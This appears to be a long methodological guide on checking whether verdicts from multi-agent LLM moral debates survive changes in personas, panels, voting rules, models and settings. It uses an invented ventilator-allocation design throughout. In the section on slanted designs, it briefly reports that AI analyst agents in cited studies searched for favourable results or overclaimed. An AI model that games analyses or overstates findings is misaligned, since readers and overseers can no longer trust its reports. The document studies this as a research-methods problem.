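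Using models from several companies doesn't fully prevent shared errors. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right about 92% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Pairs of leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as pairs of Google's Gemini models did. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07.

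It therefore makes sense to include at least one quite different model, such as an open-weight one, when testing whether a verdict holds across base models. That model still has to be able to play the roles. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict frequently in 21% of its debates that ended without consensus. When a small model behaves like this, a different verdict may only mean that it can't follow the debate. The comprehension test for personas can screen out some of these models before the first run.

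## Applying several aggregation rules to the same ballots

An aggregation rule turns the personas' votes into one verdict. Testing another rule usually requires only recounting the votes, whereas testing another speaking order or base model requires running new debates. If every persona ranks all the options and scores how strongly it favours each, a short program can apply many voting rules to the ballots from a finished debate.

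*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared selection rules on questions that have correct answers. It applied several rules to each of 81,390 fixed sets of eight answers, so any difference in the outcome had to come from the rule.

Recounting the same ballots under another rule is valid only if the original rule did not shape the debate. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven decision rules on panels of three personas. Under the four voting rules, voting began after the third round. The three consensus rules ended the debate once enough personas agreed, which took 1.42 rounds on average. On murder-mystery puzzles, the voting rules averaged 54.8% correct (excluding approval voting, which often produced no decision) and the consensus rules 28.4%. Some of that gap may come from differences in the length and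 style of the debates, which a recount could not have reproduced. Again excluding approval voting, rules of the same family differed by at most about five percentage points on each of the six tasks.

### What the ballot should record

ADEPT asked each persona for one option, so most other aggregation rules cannot be applied to its ballots. A fuller ballot asks for a ranking without ties and a score from 0 to 10 for each option. The scores show whether a persona finds its second choice nearly as good as its first or barely tolerable, which a ranking does not.

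Asking only which options a persona approves of is less useful. In Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, approval voting produced no decision in 59% of cases, because the models often approved of everything. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) cites earlier work finding that the order of the options on the ballot can also sway models' votes. The program should therefore shuffle the options for each ballot and log the order. It should also count the ballots whose scores contradict their ranking.

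### The rules and what they assume

| Rule | How to find the verdict | Assumption about the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The option with the most first choices wins. | Only first choices matter. |
| Majority | An option needs more than half of the first choices. | Without a favourite that most personas share, the panel has no verdict. |
| Supermajority | An option needs a larger share, such as two thirds. | A sizeable minority may block a verdict. |
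| Unanimity | Every persona must choose the same option. | A single objection is enough to block a verdict. |
| Borda count | With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. The highest total wins. | The step from first to second is worth as much as the step from second to third, for every persona. |
| Pairwise majority (Condorcet) | An option wins if it beats each of the others in a head-to-head count. | Only the order of the options matters, and strength of feeling does not. |
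| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first choices, pass its ballots to their next choice, and repeat until one option has more than half. | A lower choice matters only after the higher ones are out. |
| Credence-weighted voting | Multiply each persona's score for an option by the credence in its moral view, then add up. The highest total wins. | All personas use the scale in the same way, and somebody can defend the credences. |
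| Judge model | A separate model reads the debate and picks an option. | The judge weighs the arguments fairly. |

A credence is a degree of confidence in a moral view, and the credences add up to 1. *Accounting for Context* (2026) uses a credence-weighted mean to rank actions when several ethical theories disagree.

Several of these rules can fail to produce a verdict. Pairwise majorities can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

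The name given to an aggregation rule does not reliably identify the rule a study used. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey, lists "majority vote" as the most common decision method (46.4%, compared with 13.4% for a judge's evaluation and 5.2% for weighted votes), but defines it as choosing the answer with the most votes, which is plurality.

### Recounting ADEPT's ballots

Option 2 won 4–2 in both of Zohny's debates, so a single recount covers both.

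| Rule | Votes needed out of six | Result for Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | More than any rival | Wins |
| Majority | 4 | Wins |
| At least two thirds | 4 | Wins |
| More than two thirds | 5 | No verdict |
| Three quarters | 5 | No verdict |
| Unanimity | 6 | No verdict |

The two-thirds result depends on how the rule is worded. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debates about legal questions, defines a supermajority as more than 66%. Four votes out of six (66.7%) meet that threshold but not "more than two thirds".

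If each persona voted for its favourite, the ballots also determine the winner under two of the ranked rules. An option that more than half of the voters rank first wins every head-to-head count and any instant runoff, regardless of the rest of the rankings.

The Borda result is unknown. With four options, a first place earns 3 points, so Option 2 has at least 12. In the second debate, Option 3 has 6 points from the deontologist and the virtue ethicist. It would reach 14 if the other four personas all ranked it second, which is plausible because Option 3 also protects patients already on a ventilator. Option 2 would then win 16–14 if both dissenters ranked it second, tie if both ranked it third, and lose if both ranked it last.

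In the first debate, weighting the votes by credence would overturn the verdict only if the views of the two dissenters, the consequentialist and the nurse, had a combined credence above 50%.

### Seven personas and three possible winners

Suppose seven personas choose between three rules for ventilators. Option A lets doctors move a ventilator to another patient whenever its user's score worsens, B lets them do so only after a week's trial, and C never lets them. From best to worst, three personas rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A.

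For the credence-weighted rule, A's three supporters give 10 to A, 2 to B and 0 to C. The other four give 10 to their first choice, 5 to their second and 0 to A.

| Rule | Verdict | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 3 first choices, against 2 and 2 |
| Majority, two thirds, unanimity | None | A has only 3 of 7 |
| Borda count | B | 9 points, against 6 and 6 |
| Pairwise majority | B | Beats A 4–3 and C 5–2 |
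| Instant runoff, removing C first | B | Beats A 4–3 |
| Instant runoff, removing B first | C | Beats A 4–3 |
| Instant runoff, removing B and C together | A | The only option left |
| Credence-weighted, equal credences | B | 5.1, against 4.3 and 4.3 |
| Credence-weighted, 20% for each of A's supporters and 10% for each other persona | A | 6.0, against 4.2 and 3.0 |

Plurality picks A, which a majority ranks last and which loses head-to-head to both B and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls this the most pervasive problem with plurality. It happens here because B and C split the votes of the personas who oppose A. If the researcher had left C off the menu, B would have beaten A 4–3. The same could happen with ADEPT's menu, where Options 1 and 4 both allow withdrawal.

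The instant runoff starts with B and C tied for the fewest first choices, and published conventions for handling such ties differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy removes all tied options at once, so A wins. Singh's Harvard lecture notes, *Voting Rules* (2026), remove the tied option that comes first alphabetically, so C wins. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) removes the tied option that ranks lowest in a priority list fixed in advance, so B wins if that list is alphabetical. Small panels tie often, so the researcher should choose a tie-breaking rule before the first run and report any verdict that depends on it as a tie.

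A recount also treats each ballot as sincere, but a persona that knows the rule may vote tactically. Under plurality, C's two supporters could vote for B to stop A, their last choice, from winning. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues start from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which proves that with three or more options that can all win, every deterministic rule except a dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting its preferences. The result of a recount may therefore differ from what the panel would have decided under that rule. Keeping the rule out of the prompts makes tactical voting less likely.

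Singh gives a profile of 100 voters and five options in which plurality, Borda, pairwise majority and instant runoff each pick a different winner. Teachers choose such profiles because they are extreme, so invented examples like this one exaggerate how often rules disagree. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) provides some evidence from real results, rescoring a contest between AI agents under three voting rules. The same agent came first under all three, once in a tie, while another came second, sixth or joint first, depending on the rule. A panel's winning option may similarly be more robust to the choice of rule than its full ranking.

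### Handing the verdict to a judge model

A judge model adds one call to the 18 that an ADEPT debate already takes. Its verdict has its own noise floor, which the researcher can measure by giving the judge the same transcript 30 times.

The evidence on whether judges improve on a vote is mixed, and most of it comes from questions with correct answers. In the frozen answer sets, when correct answers were present but outnumbered, the judge's top choice did better than a majority vote on 54.5% of questions and worse on 24.5%. When most of the answers were correct, it did better on 8.7% and worse on 17.6%. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) cites a result less favourable to judges from He and colleagues (2026), whose judge read the whole debate and could overturn the majority, but only 42.7% of its reversals were correct.

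Without correct answers, nobody can tell whether a judge that overrules a moral panel responded to a better argument or to its own leaning. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) used a simple majority vote on its moral cases to avoid the biases of model-written summaries. Researchers who use a judge can measure how much the verdict depends on the judge's leaning by giving judges opposite prior beliefs and the same transcript. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each judge a prior belief and tells it to use only that belief and the arguments.

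### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

The rules so far combine votes on the conclusion. A panel can also vote on the reasons for it, and the two results can conflict even when no member makes a logical error. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

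| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The defendant goes free if the court counts the votes on liability, but is liable if the court counts the votes on each of the two reasons and draws the conclusion from them. In another example, three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each of the three conditions for doing so has majority support, yet all three workers reject the sacrifice.

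List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma and prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual judgments, count all members equally, apply the same rule to every proposition and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. Mongin (2012) separates the problem of the court's choice between two procedures from the problem that the majority's judgments are inconsistent when taken together.

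A ventilator panel could run into both. Suppose a hospital board says that doctors may move a ventilator only if doing so is lawful and saves more lives. If three personas vote as the judges did, a majority will find that moving it is lawful and a majority will find that it saves more lives, but a majority will also vote against moving it. Researchers can detect this only if the ballot has a separate question for each condition.

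Voting on reasons works only if the whole panel agrees on how the reasons determine the conclusion. ADEPT's deontologist would not allow reallocation merely because it was lawful and saved lives, so the panel's votes on those two points do not lead to a shared conclusion. The method therefore suits panels that apply criteria set by someone else better than panels that argue about what the criteria should be.

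### Reading a verdict that depends on the rule

Comparing the results under different rules shows how the panel is divided. If a verdict passes under a majority rule but fails under a supermajority rule, most of the panel favours it, but the minority is large enough to block it. The reader then has to decide how much protection that minority deserves, which is why the rule counts as a substantive choice by default. If plurality disagrees with Borda and pairwise majority, as with the seven personas, opponents of the plurality winner have probably split their votes among the other options. If the verdict changes only with the credences, the disagreement is about which moral view to trust.

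Ersoz's jury simulations are an example of the first kind. Six of the GPT-4o runs started at 11–1 for guilty, and the jurors changed at most three votes in any run. All six ended without a verdict because the rule required unanimity, but a simple majority rule would have produced a guilty verdict in each.

Agreement between rules can also mislead, because debate may remove the disagreement among panelists that would have led the rules to different verdicts. Shu had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct, first independently and then after reading one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable answer in every round, the share of unanimous panels rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate. A unanimous panel gives the same verdict under every rule that counts votes. Applying the rules to the pre-debate votes as well shows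 whether their verdicts differed before the debate.

Results under different rules are not independent evidence, because they come from the same ballots. An option with a majority of first choices always wins under plurality, majority, pairwise majority and instant runoff, so agreement among those four rules shows only that the panel had such a majority. Applying nine rules to 30 debates gives 270 results, but the sample is still 30 debates. If one unusual speech by the legal arbiter moves three votes, it can change the verdict under most of the rules. Each rule therefore needs its own survival rate, and any statistical test has to count each debate, not each recount, as one observation.

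## Combining the choices into one set of runs

The options for persona wording, panel, speaking order, temperature and base model multiply, so a study that varies all of them together can need hundreds of debates. A researcher can change one choice at a time from a reference setup, run every combination of options, run a balanced fraction of the combinations, or draw some of them at random.

### What one change at a time misses

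Suppose a researcher runs ADEPT's second panel 30 times in each of four setups. The table gives invented counts of the runs in which Option 2 wins.

| | Legal arbiter speaks last | Legal arbiter speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| **Persona files in prose** | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| **Persona files as lists** | 27 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

Changing one choice at a time can make the same panel's verdict look stable or fragile, depending on the starting setup. Someone who starts from prose files with the arbiter speaking last runs three of the four setups and finds a stable verdict. They miss the fourth, where both choices are changed and Option 2 wins only 6 times. Someone who starts from that fourth setup finds that either change raises Option 2's wins from 6 to 27, and concludes that the verdict is fragile.

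*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) proves geometrically that changing one input at a time is inefficient. If every input runs from −1 to 1, the possible combinations fill a cube with one dimension per input. Changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the ball that just fits inside the cube. With two inputs the ball covers 79% of the space, but with ten it covers 0.25%, so the method leaves 99.75% unexplored. Saltelli gives that figure in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), and adds that about 96% of sensitivity analyses published in 2014 never varied their inputs together. The 99.75% figure doesn't apply to choices such as who sits on a panel, which have no centre or scale, but changing those one at a time still misses the combinations in which several differ.

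Such combinations occur in real multiverses. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, reanalyzed the hurricane data and measured how much each of seven analysis choices moved the result. Whether to use the logarithm of storm damage ranked third. But when they averaged over the other six choices first, its effect fell to 0.1% of the total they had measured for it. Using the logarithm moved the estimate a lot, but in different directions depending on the other choices.

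Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found something similar when AI agents analysed survey data on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Among 4,392 analyses that passed a methodological review, no single choice separated the positive results from the negative ones. But given one positive and one negative analysis, a statistical model using all the choices behind each identified which was positive 92% of the time.

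### A design with 144 setups

The following invented design crosses five choices for the ventilator debate.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Persona wording | Reference, paraphrase, list, longer text | 4 |
| Seat allocation | ADEPT's first panel, its second panel, and a mix of the two | 3 |
| Speaking order | Three orders of the six seats | 3 |
| Temperature | 0.7 and 1 | 2 |
| Base model | One commercial model and one open-weight model | 2 |

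Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 setups. Running each setup five times makes 720 debates and, at 18 calls per debate, about 12,960 model calls. Counting each debate's ballots three ways (by plurality, by a threshold of more than two thirds, and by Borda) gives 2,160 verdicts without any more calls.

Testing one change at a time would need only 10 setups: the reference, plus three other wordings, two other panels, two other orders, one other temperature and one other model. That is 50 debates instead of 720. But it would not test the other 134 setups, which each differ from the reference in at least two choices.

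Crossing also makes better use of a fixed number of debates. Dividing 720 debates evenly among the 10 setups would give each setup 72 runs, so the comparison between temperatures would use 72 debates at each temperature. The crossed design uses 360 at each, because every debate contributes to all five comparisons. This advantage shrinks if the effect of temperature varies a lot between setups, but then a comparison at a single reference setup would be misleading anyway.

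Five repeats of a setup are too few to establish its verdict, so the reference setup should get another 25 runs to measure its noise floor. Because Del Giudice and Gangestad advise against mixing different kinds of choice, the 144 setups form three multiverses of 48, one for each panel, with separate figures for the two base models in each.

### Running fewer setups

A balanced fraction leaves out some setups in a planned way. Here is one for wording, temperature and base model, which have 16 combinations.

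| Persona wording | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Paraphrase | Model 2 | Model 1 |
| List | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Longer text | Model 2 | Model 1 |

In these eight combinations, each wording appears once with each temperature and once with each model, and each temperature appears twice with each model. Crossing them with the nine combinations of panel and speaking order gives 72 setups, half of the original design. No smaller set can be perfectly balanced, because the number of setups must be divisible by both nine (panels by orders) and eight (wordings by temperatures).

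Running fewer setups makes some effects harder to separate. Model 2 runs at temperature 1 only with the reference and list wordings. If that pairing of model and temperature flips the verdict, those two wordings will look partly responsible, and the researcher can't rule this out from the data. A balanced fraction is therefore safest when the researcher can follow up a surprising result by running the missing setups.

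The simplest alternative is to draw setups at random. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, tested how many setups researchers need to rank the choices by influence. They compared plain random draws with two other methods. "Round robin" cycles through every option of every choice, drawing a setup that contains each one. "Sketching" favours setups that a simple linear model marks as informative. On average, the methods needed about 20% of the full multiverse. On a real multiverse of 2,977 analyses, round robin needed 9.7%, sketching 10.4% and plain random draws 16.2%.

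Round robin and sketching draw some setups more often than others, so the average result must give the oversampled setups less weight. They did better largely because they found options that appear in few setups. No option is rare in a fully crossed design of 144 setups, so plain random draws should do nearly as well. Liu and colleagues also found no gain from either method when two choices mattered only in combination.

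Random sampling can miss rare combinations. A sample of 36 of the 144 setups would almost certainly include any given pairing of a wording with a model, but it would miss a given combination of wording, model and speaking order 17% of the time. Rewolinski and colleagues built a harder case, with twelve two-way choices and a failure that occurs in only 32 of the 4,096 combinations. The choice that triggers the failure ranked last by average influence but first by the largest change it could cause. A random sample of 100 setups would miss all 32 failures about 45% of the time.

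| Design | Setups | Debates at 5 repeats | Model calls | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 10 | 50 | 900 | Anything that needs two changes |
| Random quarter | 36 | 180 | 3,240 | Rare combinations |
| Balanced half | 72 | 360 | 6,480 | Which of several entangled choices caused a flip |
| Full crossing | 144 | 720 | 12,960 | Options that nobody listed |

### What to cut first

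The first thing to cut is the number of repeats. Going from five runs per setup to three leaves 432 debates, 216 at each temperature. Each setup needs at least two runs, because with only one the researcher cannot separate noise from the effects of particular combinations of choices. The reference setup keeps its 30 runs.

Next, the researcher can run only the balanced half, which takes exactly as many runs as dropping the second temperature but still tests both temperatures. If the budget is still too small, the researcher can keep only the two wordings that differ most in layout, and then test temperature on the reference setup only. The base models and the panels should be cut last, since the evidence so far suggests that they change verdicts most.

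A small pilot that changes one choice at a time and drops those with no effect can miss choices that matter in combination. In the table at the start of this section, such a pilot would drop both persona layout and speaking order, which together overturn the verdict.

### Pairing runs and counting debates

The crossed design contains 72 pairs of setups that differ only in temperature, 0.7 or 1. It also contains 36 sets of four that differ only in wording, and 48 sets of three each for panels and speaking orders. Rewolinski and colleagues calculate how much the results vary within each matched set and then average over the sets, so differences between panels or models cannot distort the comparison.

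Their measure assumes that each setup has one fixed result, as a data analysis usually does, but debates vary from run to run. If two setups both give the reference verdict 80% of the time, the shares observed in five runs of each will still differ by 19 percentage points on average. The researcher therefore has to compare the spread within the sets with the spread that noise alone would produce.

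Giving paired runs the same seed does no harm, but the benefit is limited because changing the prompt changes the probabilities being sampled. Running the members of a pair close together matters more, in case the provider updates its model. Shuffling the order of the pairs also means that if the money runs out, the completed runs cover a random part of the design instead of, say, only the first panel.

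The 720 debates contain 12,960 model outputs and 4,320 votes, but the sample size is 720 because votes within a debate are not independent. If the correlation between them were 0.5, for example, treating all 4,320 as separate observations would make the error bars about half as wide as they should be. The same issue arises in LLMRagent's *A deliberation experiment*, a tutorial for an R package for simulated discussions. It compares panels with and without a fiscal sceptic, with five debates each, and tabulates the 15 votes and five decisions per condition. The votes are useful for describing what happened, but a test of the sceptic's influence has only five observations per condition.

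Even 720 can overstate the effective sample size, because debates under one setup share its quirks. The whole design includes only two base models, so it can show whether the verdict holds for those two, but a claim about language models in general would rest on a sample of two.

### How a design can be slanted

A slanted multiverse is more persuasive than a single slanted run because it looks thorough, and even an honest researcher can produce one. Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four research questions, told all of them to analyse the data rigorously, and let each fit 100 statistical models over ten rounds. The opposing camps had nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap widened as each agent used its results to decide what to try next, and widened further when it chose which model to report. A researcher who adds persona wordings after seeing the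 first verdicts faces the same risk.

If the open-weight model reverses the verdict, a researcher can leave it out, call it too weak to play the roles, and report that the verdict is stable across the remaining 72 setups. The exclusion may be justified, but only a competence test fixed in advance can show whether it is.

Padding the set of runs can make a finding look stronger than it is. In an invented example, the verdict holds under two of four persona wordings, or 50%. Adding six light paraphrases of a wording under which it holds raises the figure to 8 of 10, or 80%, though the researcher has learned almost nothing new. Padding can also make a finding look weaker than it is. According to *IPMAN*, Auspurg (2025) criticised the study with 3.6 billion specifications for overstating uncertainty, because many of them were poorly justified and some violated the assumptions of the statistical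 method.

**Dropping failed runs.** Debates fail when a model refuses a role, returns an unreadable ballot or exceeds the length limit, and these failures cluster in certain setups. In a multiverse analysis of text classification, *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports that some setups left so many texts unclassified that the later analysis failed, and that the missing results did not appear to be random. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out 4,946 complete data analyses and excluded a third as invalid. The exclusion rate ranged from 3% to 84% across combinations of model and persona. They had good reasons to exclude these runs, since in many of them the agent searched for favourable results or overclaimed, but the remaining runs were not a random sample.

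A simple way to handle failed debates is to calculate the result twice, counting them all against the reference verdict and then all for it. If 10 of 100 debates fail and 81 of the other 90 give the reference verdict, the usual figure, which leaves out the failures, is 90%. The two calculations give 81% and 91%. If a conclusion holds at both figures, it doesn't depend on how the failures are counted.

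### Fixing the plan and the weights

The main remedy is to register the plan with a timestamp before the first run. For a moral debate, the plan should contain:

- the definition of the verdict and the reference verdict;
- every option of every choice, with a reason for including it, and the options left out, with a reason for that too;
- the tests that a base model or persona text must pass;
- the rule for failed runs, such as one rerun under identical settings and then a place in the count of failures;
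- what to cut if the money runs out;
- the weight of each setup in any overall figure.

Weighting every setup equally is also a choice. In the padding example, the researcher could give each of the four distinct wordings a quarter of the weight, with the near-duplicates sharing one of those quarters, which brings the figure back to 50%. Rewolinski and colleagues similarly allow weights for plausibility. Publishing the results of every setup lets readers who disagree with the weights apply their own.

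Miao and colleagues make the weighting explicit in the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among all the analyses that somebody could reasonably have run. It is twice the weighted share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction, so it is defined only once the researcher declares the weights. When they applied it to human researchers' analyses of the immigration question, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people reported typical analyses.

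The same calculation works for a debate's vote count. Suppose all six personas chose Option 2 in a published debate, but a later crossed design gives that result in 2% of its runs (an invented figure). The m-value is 0.04, so the published debate was unusual, whether by luck or by selection.

### Choices that nobody listed

Registration covers only the choices that the researcher thought of. Bertran and colleagues sorted the decisions in their agents' analyses into a fixed list of 21 categories. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined 207 of those analyses, all of one dataset about football referees and red cards, and found that 33% of the 1,120 decisions recovered from them fell outside the list.

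Balaji and colleagues then built a map of decisions from the analysis code, without starting from a list of decisions. They pooled 204 of the agents' analyses with 19 by human teams and found 317 decision points, most of which came up in only a few analyses. The original study's codebook had no counterpart for 60% of the most used decision points. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. The total of 317 is approximate, since repeating the last step of the mapping on identical input gave between 281 and 317 points, but the frequently used points were the same each time.

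Undocumented choices do not always affect the conclusion. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents one human team's documented method and let them fill in whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the conclusion did not change. Balaji and colleagues note that in another case from the same study, an unlisted decision did change the conclusion.

Debate programs also contain hidden choices, such as how the program shortens a long transcript, what it does with a ballot that names two options, and whether a persona sees its own earlier speeches. The test by Bertran and colleagues is easy to adapt. The researcher gives several programmers or coding agents the written description of the debate and asks each to write the program. Wherever their programs differ, the description left a choice open, and running the programs shows whether that choice changes the verdict.

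### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works in a laboratory because the data do not exist when the researcher commits to the plan. With a released language model, anyone can privately query the model, find a setup that gives the desired verdict, and then register it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose developing the procedure on current models, registering it with precise criteria for which future models qualify, and running the confirmatory study on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

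They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI. In the other, models judged which of two days of food diaries contained fewer calories, and the later day should come out lower half the time. Across 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings, they looked for configurations that produced a false effect and checked whether the next model reproduced it. The next model failed to reproduce it in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. They also registered their own study in March 2026. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them failed to reproduce it on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying release.

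The protection is partial, since about a quarter of the false effects carried over. Some of those that didn't may have been chance results to begin with. The diary task counted a configuration as successful if the later day won at least 53 of 100 comparisons. A model guessing at random would meet that threshold about three times in ten.

For moral debates, the method is most informative when the verdict survives. A researcher could register the ventilator design, run the balanced half on the next qualifying model, and compare the result with the registered reference verdict. If the verdict holds, that cannot be because someone tuned the personas to the new model. If it changes, the researcher may have overfitted the setup to the old model, or the new model may have different moral leanings, and the run alone cannot show which. The wait can be short, since Thomas and colleagues had six qualifying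 models to test after their March registration.

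## Reporting how often the verdict survives

Suppose a researcher has run the full ventilator design, with its 144 setups and 720 debates, and counted the ballots under each of the three rules. Option 2, the reference verdict, wins in 1,530 of the 2,160 results, or 70.8%. (All results for this design are invented.) A reader can't tell from that percentage alone whether Option 2 loses some of the time under all conditions or almost all of the time under a few.

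### The survival rate

The survival rate is the weighted average, over all setups, of the share of runs that give the reference verdict. If a setup has weight w, and k of its n runs give the verdict, then:

survival rate = Σ w × k/n

The weights come from the registered plan and add up to 1. When every setup has the same weight and the same number of runs, the formula reduces to a simple share, here 1,530 out of 2,160.

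The weights matter when some setups have more runs than others. If one setup gives the verdict in 27 of 30 runs and another in 1 of 5, the pooled share is 28 of 35, or 80%, but the average of the two setups' shares is 55%. The reference setup in the ventilator design has 25 extra runs, so pooling all the runs would count it six times.

A survival rate of 70.8% is the share of setups in which the verdict held, not the probability that the verdict is right. *IPMAN* borrows the term "illusion of probability" for confusing the two, which is easy to do when a chart shows only how often each result occurs. The most common result in a multiverse is no more likely to be true than the others, because its frequency depends on which setups the researcher listed.

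### Breaking the rate down

The next table splits the 2,160 results by panel and aggregation rule, the two substantive choices. Each cell covers 240 debates.

| Panel | Plurality | Borda | More than two thirds | All three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADEPT's first panel | 240 (100%) | 238 (99%) | 206 (86%) | 684 of 720 (95%) |
| ADEPT's second panel | 228 (95%) | 222 (93%) | 162 (68%) | 612 of 720 (85%) |
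| Mixed panel | 114 (48%) | 104 (43%) | 16 (7%) | 234 of 720 (32.5%) |

The verdict holds in 90% of results for ADEPT's two panels together and in 32.5% for the mixed panel, so no panel matches the overall figure of 70.8%. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* separated three well-known multiverses by their causal assumptions. This left one finding of fragility unchanged, traced another to specifications that no defensible assumption supported, and reversed the third.

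The report should also give the worst setup in each panel. The lowest of many results is partly due to chance. If all 144 setups produced the verdict in 90% of their debates, there would be a 71% chance that at least one of them produced it in two or fewer of its five runs. Researchers should therefore rerun the worst setup and report the new result next to the old one. For example, the worst setup by plurality in the second panel has list-style persona files, the legal arbiter speaking first, the open-weight model and temperature 1. Option 2 wins 1 of its 5 original debates and 20 of 30 new ones.

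### How much each choice contributes

A variance share, written η² (eta squared), measures how much of the variation in results goes with one choice. Each result counts as 1 if it gives the reference verdict and 0 if it doesn't. For seat allocation, the calculation is:

- Variation between panels: 720 × (0.242² + 0.142² + 0.383²) = 162. The numbers in brackets are the distances of the three panels' rates from the overall rate.
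- Total variation: 2,160 × 0.708 × 0.292 = 446.
- η² = 162 / 446 = 0.36.

| Choice | Survival rate under each option | η² |
|---|---|---|
| Seat allocation | First panel 95%, second 85%, mixed 32.5% | 0.364 |
| Aggregation rule | Plurality 80.8%, Borda 78.3%, more than two thirds 53.3% | 0.075 |
| Base model | Commercial 75.7%, open-weight 65.9% | 0.012 |
| Persona wording | Reference 74.1%, paraphrase 73.0%, longer text 71.9%, list 64.4% | 0.007 |
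| Speaking order | 72.6%, 71.1%, 68.8% | 0.001 |
| Temperature | 72.0% at 0.7, 69.6% at 1 | 0.001 |

The six shares add up to 46% of the variance. The other 54% comes from combinations of choices and from differences between runs of the same setup. A choice with a small share can still matter in practice. The list format, for example, accounts for less than 1% of the variance but lowers the survival rate by almost ten points. A report should therefore give both the survival rates and the shares.

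Variance shares also depend on which options the researcher included. Without the mixed panel, the share due to seats would fall from 36% to 3%, even though the other two panels would behave the same.

Engineers and modellers know the same quantity as a first-order Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a choice X and a result Y, with variance written Var, it is:

first-order index = Var(average of Y for each option of X) / Var(Y)

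This misses choices that matter only in combination, which the total Sobol index includes. To calculate it, the researcher holds every choice except X fixed, measures the variance of Y as X changes, averages this variance over all the settings of the other choices, and divides by Var(Y).

The earlier example of persona layout and speaking order shows the difference between first-order and total indices. Option 2 won 28 of 30 debates with prose files and the legal arbiter speaking last, 27 after either switching to lists or changing the speaking order alone, and 6 after both changes. The variance of these four win rates is 0.095. The win rate averages 91.7% with prose files and 55% with lists, which gives layout a first-order index of 0.35. Speaking order has the same index. The interaction between the two choices accounts for the remaining 0.29, so each has a total index of 0.65. If either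 change alone reversed the verdict and both together restored it, both first-order indices would be 0 and both total indices would be 1.

Total indices need a correction for run-to-run noise, because a calculation on single debates would attribute that noise to whichever choice the researcher was examining. It is better to calculate them from each setup's rate and subtract the variance expected from noise. For a setup with a true rate of 80% and five runs, that variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.032. Total indices cannot be calculated from a design that changes one choice at a time.

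### Drawing a specification curve for a verdict

A specification curve normally orders numerical estimates by size. It can't order verdicts such as "Option 2" this way, but it can order specifications by the share of runs that give a particular verdict.

1. Draw one bar per setup, with a height equal to the share of its runs that give the reference verdict, and order the bars from lowest to highest. Five runs allow only six heights, so the researcher also needs a fixed order for ties, such as by base model and then by wording.
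2. Fill the rest of each bar with colours for the other outcomes, keeping "no verdict" separate from a win for another option.
3. Under the bars, draw a row for every option of every choice, and mark the options that each setup used.
4. Add a horizontal line at the reference setup's rate over its 30 runs, so that readers can see how far the other setups fall from it.

The low end is the place to start reading. If most of the marks there are in one row, that row's option is associated with the failures. If they are in two rows, the failures may occur only when both options are used together. Simonsohn and colleagues read their hurricane chart this way and found that a negative estimate, meaning fewer deaths from hurricanes with feminine names, required an unusual combination that included ignoring the year, taking the logarithm of damage and using ordinary regression.

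The chart soon becomes crowded, so Simonsohn and colleagues drew only the most extreme of their 1,728 results and a random 200 of the others. *Making Uncertainty Visible* divides 960 combinations among six charts, by classification algorithm and type of regression. For a debate, the natural division is one chart per panel. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a reanalysis of ten papers, uses one chart per paper. Each chart has a dark mark for every specification under which the finding survives and shows only the three choices that most often overturned it. This suits a yes-or-no outcome well, but the chart doesn't show readers that the other choices made little difference.

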